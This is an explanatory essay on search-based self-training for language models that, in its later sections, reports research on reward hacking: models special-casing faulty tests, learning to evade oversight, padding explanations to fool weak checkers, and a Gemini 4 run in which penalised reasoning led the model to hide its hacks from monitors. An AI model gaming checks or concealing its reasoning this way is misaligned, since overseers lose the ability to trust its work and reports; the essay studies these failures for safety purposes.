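The simplest search over texts is *best-of-n*, which writes n complete answers and picks the one with the highest score. If a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts and the checker is exact, eight attempts yield a correct answer 83% of the time. The next problem requires another eight attempts, because the search hasn't changed the model's weights. Wei and colleagues report that tree search routinely improves on a model's single most probable answer by 10–40% in mathematics and programming, where checkers are reliable.

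To make the gain last, the program can train on the answers that pass. If p(y) is the model's probability of writing text y, and A(y) is 1 when the checker accepts y and 0 otherwise, the training target is

π(y) = p(y) A(y) / Σ p(y′) A(y′)

This removes rejected texts and leaves the relative proportions of the accepted ones unchanged. If the checker tests only the answer, any line of reasoning that ends in an accepted answer stays in the target.

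An unreliable judge does harm in both uses. Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest score, so it favours answers that the judge overrates, much as breadth-first search favoured overrated states in MuZero. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) trained judges to imitate a "true" reward and found cases in which the true reward rose and then fell as n increased, and others in which it fell from the start. The rise and fall was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data for the judge. A well-tuned selection rule that doesn't always take the top-scoring answer largely prevented the fall.

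In best-of-n, each mistake affects one answer. Training on the selected answers can teach the model to repeat the mistake, especially on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 20% of the time, one in six accepted answers is wrong. If it is right 1% of the time, about five in six are wrong.

The training record may not reveal this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which a checker provides the reward, and shows that rising rewards can hide a growing share of *reward hacks*, answers that score well without doing what the task intended. In the paper's setting, even a monitor with access to every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient can't tell which accepted answers are correct, because the record would look the same if different ones were. It needs some evidence of correctness from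 outside the checker.

### rStar-Math and DeepSeek-R1

The survey includes rStar-Math, a self-training system that Microsoft researchers published in January 2025. The system ran four rounds of tree search and training on 747,000 mathematics problems. Each solution step included Python code, and the search dropped steps whose code failed to run. It scored the remaining steps by how often solutions containing them reached the right answer. The system then trained the language model on the best complete solutions and the judge model on pairs of better and worse steps.

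On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 58.8% to 90.0%. The second figure includes search at test time. Without search, the trained model scored about 78%, so roughly 20 of the 31 points came from changes to its weights. A much larger model wrote the solutions for the first round, so not all of the gain was self-improvement.

In the same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained without tree search. DeepSeek had tried tree search and gave two reasons for dropping it. First, text has far more possible continuations than chess. DeepSeek limited how many the search could try from each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on solutions that were only locally good. Second, the judge guides every step of the search, and a good one was hard to train, so the model did not keep improving from round to round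 as AlphaGo had. DeepSeek still expected tree search to help at test time with a judge trained beforehand.

R1 instead learned from groups of complete answers to the same question. Rule-based checks scored the answers, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. If every answer in a group failed, the model learned nothing from their scores. During training, the model learned to write longer solutions in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, so it did some of the searching in the text it wrote. DeepSeek then trained smaller models on about 800,000 selected examples, mostly R1's written reasoning.

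Researchers have continued to use tree search since R1. According to Wei and colleagues, researchers now use it to label individual reasoning steps for training judge models, and they have extended self-training loops to medicine, chemistry and models that handle images. AlphaProof also uses tree search.

### Lessons from board games

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) avoided both of DeepSeek's difficulties by searching in board games and translating the results into text. For each of four small games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello, they trained an expert with EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that needs less training data. Each expert then played both sides from random openings, with 50 simulations per move.

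Each record of a search keeps:

- the position and its legal moves
- the chosen move, the share of visits each move received and the estimated value of the position
- for the moves it exports, the visit count, a value where one exists and a line of play

A program replays these lines under the real rules and discards any record it can't reproduce. This catches impossible positions that the expert's learned model may have generated, but not mistaken values. The program then writes a short explanation that covers the chosen move, at most one alternative and, if available, one reply by the opponent. AlphaGo Zero's labels don't include such replies.

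The collection has 15,600 examples. Four-fifths are requests for a move, and the rest are questions about the board, such as whether a move is legal or what the position will be after it.

Molfetta and colleagues trained language models on these examples in two ways. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the explanation and the move. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the model is given only the position and writes its own answer. A frozen copy of the model, which is also given the expert's explanation, computes probabilities for each next word of that answer, and training moves the model's probabilities towards them. The model therefore gets guidance on the text it writes, including its mistakes. The Hex apprentice similarly learned from positions in its own games.

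A control experiment used the same self-distillation but replaced the search records with moves and brief justifications from a *rule bot*, a program that follows fixed rules of thumb. The table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks and the win rate in 15 games not used in training.

| Model | Maths: untrained | Maths: rule bot | Maths: search | Wins: untrained | Wins: rule bot | Wins: search |
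|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 | 15% | 35% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 53.7% | 55.8% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The main result, in the first row, is that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved by 12.5 points in mathematics and won three times as many games after training only on board games. But the rule bot produced 9.8 of the 12.5 points and 20 of the 30 percentage points in wins without any search. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, so it may partly have learned to finish a solution and give its answer in the required form, which would help in mathematics whatever the quality of the moves.

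The other models gained much less in mathematics. The search records added less than half a point over the rule bot for both versions of Qwen3-8B, and Llama's score fell slightly. The gains in games were more consistent across the Qwen models. However, the win rates in three of the four rows are multiples of 5%, which suggests a small number of test games. If there were 20, the difference between 35% and 45% would be two games.

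The training method mattered more than whether the training material came from search. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics score to only 30.3 and its win rate to only 20%, and reduced its share of legal moves from 65% to 35%. For Qwen3-8B with thinking on, legal moves fell from 100% to 31% and wins from 53.7% to 16.4%. Molfetta and colleagues point out that fine-tuning covers positions the expert reaches, which differ from those a weaker player reaches. Training Qwen3-8B to copy short explanations may also have disrupted its own way of reasoning.

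Using a wider variety of rules also helped. When the records came from 50 sets of rules (five games plus nine variants of each), Qwen3-4B-Base scored 39.2 in mathematics after the same number of training steps.

Molfetta and colleagues also asked whether the trained model had learned to choose moves as a search does. They found that it won most often when its moves had high search values and matched the search's first choice. This is only limited evidence that it had, because a player that finds good moves by any method will tend to win more often and to agree with a good search.

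### Right answers that taught a bad habit

In Self-Play Search Distillation, the written reasons explain why a move is good. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) studies traces whose reasons were worse than their answers.

They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test. To pass every test, the model had to write code that treated the faulty case as an exception, which the researchers counted as a hack. The experiment had four steps:

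1. Generate. An added instruction told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases. With this instruction, it hacked 28% of the time.
2. Select. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, chose honest ones and removed any remaining hacks with the help of another language model and manual checks. This left 146 examples.
3. Train. They deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the problems and honest solutions, including the reasoning. They call this *re-contextualization*.
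4. Test. They gave the trained model new problems from the same collection.

The model hacked significantly more often than before, although every training example ended in an honest solution. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, hacking decreased.

Half of the training traces mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that a test was wrong. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test incorrectly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The trace included a possible workaround for the faulty test, followed by a decision to write the correct logic first. The final code was correct.

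A simple calculation shows how such examples can increase hacking. Let m be the share of traces that consider passing a faulty test, h₁ the chance of a hack after such a trace and h₀ the chance otherwise. The total hack rate is

m h₁ + (1 − m) h₀

Suppose a model starts with m = 5%, h₁ = 60% and h₀ = 1%, which gives a hack rate of 4%. Training on honest solutions lowers h₁ to 30%, but the traces raise m to 32%, so the hack rate rises to 10%. A second model starts with the same h₁ and h₀ but already considers the tests in 80% of its traces. If training brings it to the same final values, its hack rate falls from 48% to 10%.

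The numbers are invented, but the real experiments show the same pattern. The examples written by GPT-4o-mini increased hacking in GPT-4o and decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often before the training. A commenter on the post suggested a reason why training on honest answers can still increase hacking. A model strongly tends to make its answer fit its reasoning, so training may change what the model reasons about more easily than it breaks that link.

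### Other explanations

The effect might instead come from *subliminal learning*, in which a model passes on a trait through patterns in its outputs that seem unrelated to the trait. This is expected mainly between copies of the same model. Azarbal and colleagues therefore compared deleting the instruction with leaving it in for each of the other models, and deleting it always led to more hacking. So subliminal learning can't explain the whole effect, but it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where it was strongest.

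Another commenter suspected that the filtering biased the training data. Some problems are hard to hack, so the remaining attempts might mostly be ones where the model talked about hacking but had no good opportunity. Choosing among ten attempts per problem reduces this bias, because the model usually made at least one honest attempt even on problems it often hacked. A third possibility is that some hacks remained in the data. Azarbal found and removed two or three that the automatic judge had missed, and the effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

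The most informative missing test is to train on the same code without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, the reasoning could not be the cause. Azarbal agreed that the test would be valuable but had not run it when the post appeared.

The experiment also doesn't settle what "learning the reasons" means inside the network. Alex Turner, who suggested the project, sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. One commenter separated this into two claims, that training on a trace makes that line of written reasoning more likely, and that it strengthens the internal computation that originally produced the text. The first is clearly true, but the second need not be, because the network may find an easier way to produce the same words. The results support the first claim much better than the second.

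### Rewarding behaviour and rewarding reasons

Models can also generalise from training examples in which the behaviour itself is bad. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after fine-tuning on hacks that caused minor harm, successful hacking on tasks involving serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. After fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight, hacking that required the model to evade oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The models had clearly learned something more general than the actions in the examples. But all the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the models may have learned a method for this type of task rather than a broader willingness to cause harm.

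The stated reason for a behaviour can change how broadly a model generalises from it. In *inoculation prompting*, researchers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but the hacking no longer leads to other kinds of misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that a model learns something different from breaking a rule than from acting with permission, even when the actions are the same.

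*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested rewarding good reasons directly, on tasks where a program could check exactly whether a model's explanation cited the features that determined a decision. Every run started from the same model, which scored 0.731 on new cases. After 150 steps with the exact reward for explanations, two runs reached 0.838 and 0.905. With a reward for the outcome alone, 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal, and the score fell to 0.714. The outcome-only reward failed here because it provided too little information, not because it taught a bad motive.

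The benefit depended on an exact check. When one weaker checker tested only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision, models learned to cite extra features, in one case eight when three would have been enough. A longer list is more likely to contain the right features, so the checker's score could not reveal the padding. A check on length would also have missed it, because the explanations didn't become unusually long.

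### The Gemini 4 penalty

A model's private reasoning is harder to check than these explanations, because no program can supply the true reasons for comparison. A developer can still penalize traces that mention cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning.

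Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

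If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would come from the model using fewer such words, in traces with and without hacks. Someone who judged the run only by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

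In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, though the evidence is a comparison of only two runs.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a successful shortcut, loses 0.5 for mentioning it, and earns 0.3 on average for an honest attempt. A shortcut then earns 0.5 if the model mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. Training favours taking the shortcut silently, because the shortcut is still rewarded and only mentioning it is penalized. If the checker recognized shortcuts and gave them nothing, the honest attempt would earn the most, with or without the penalty.

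*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) makes a related argument about monitors that read a model's reasoning. When a monitor's verdict is part of the reward, training pushes the model towards reasoning that gets a favorable verdict, even when the monitor is wrong. Training can therefore make disguised reasoning more common if the monitor fails to catch it.

Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. But leaving the reasoning alone also has a drawback if correct answers can reinforce the suspicious thoughts that came before them. Azarbal acknowledged this tension in the discussion of the 2025 experiment. The results seemed to support training against suspicious intentions, which many safety researchers regard as forbidden.

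A follow-up by Azarbal and others changes the prompt instead. It generates answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model to give those answers under more permissive instructions, the reverse of the earlier procedure. The traces should contain fewer bad motives from the start, without a penalty that trains the model to hide them.
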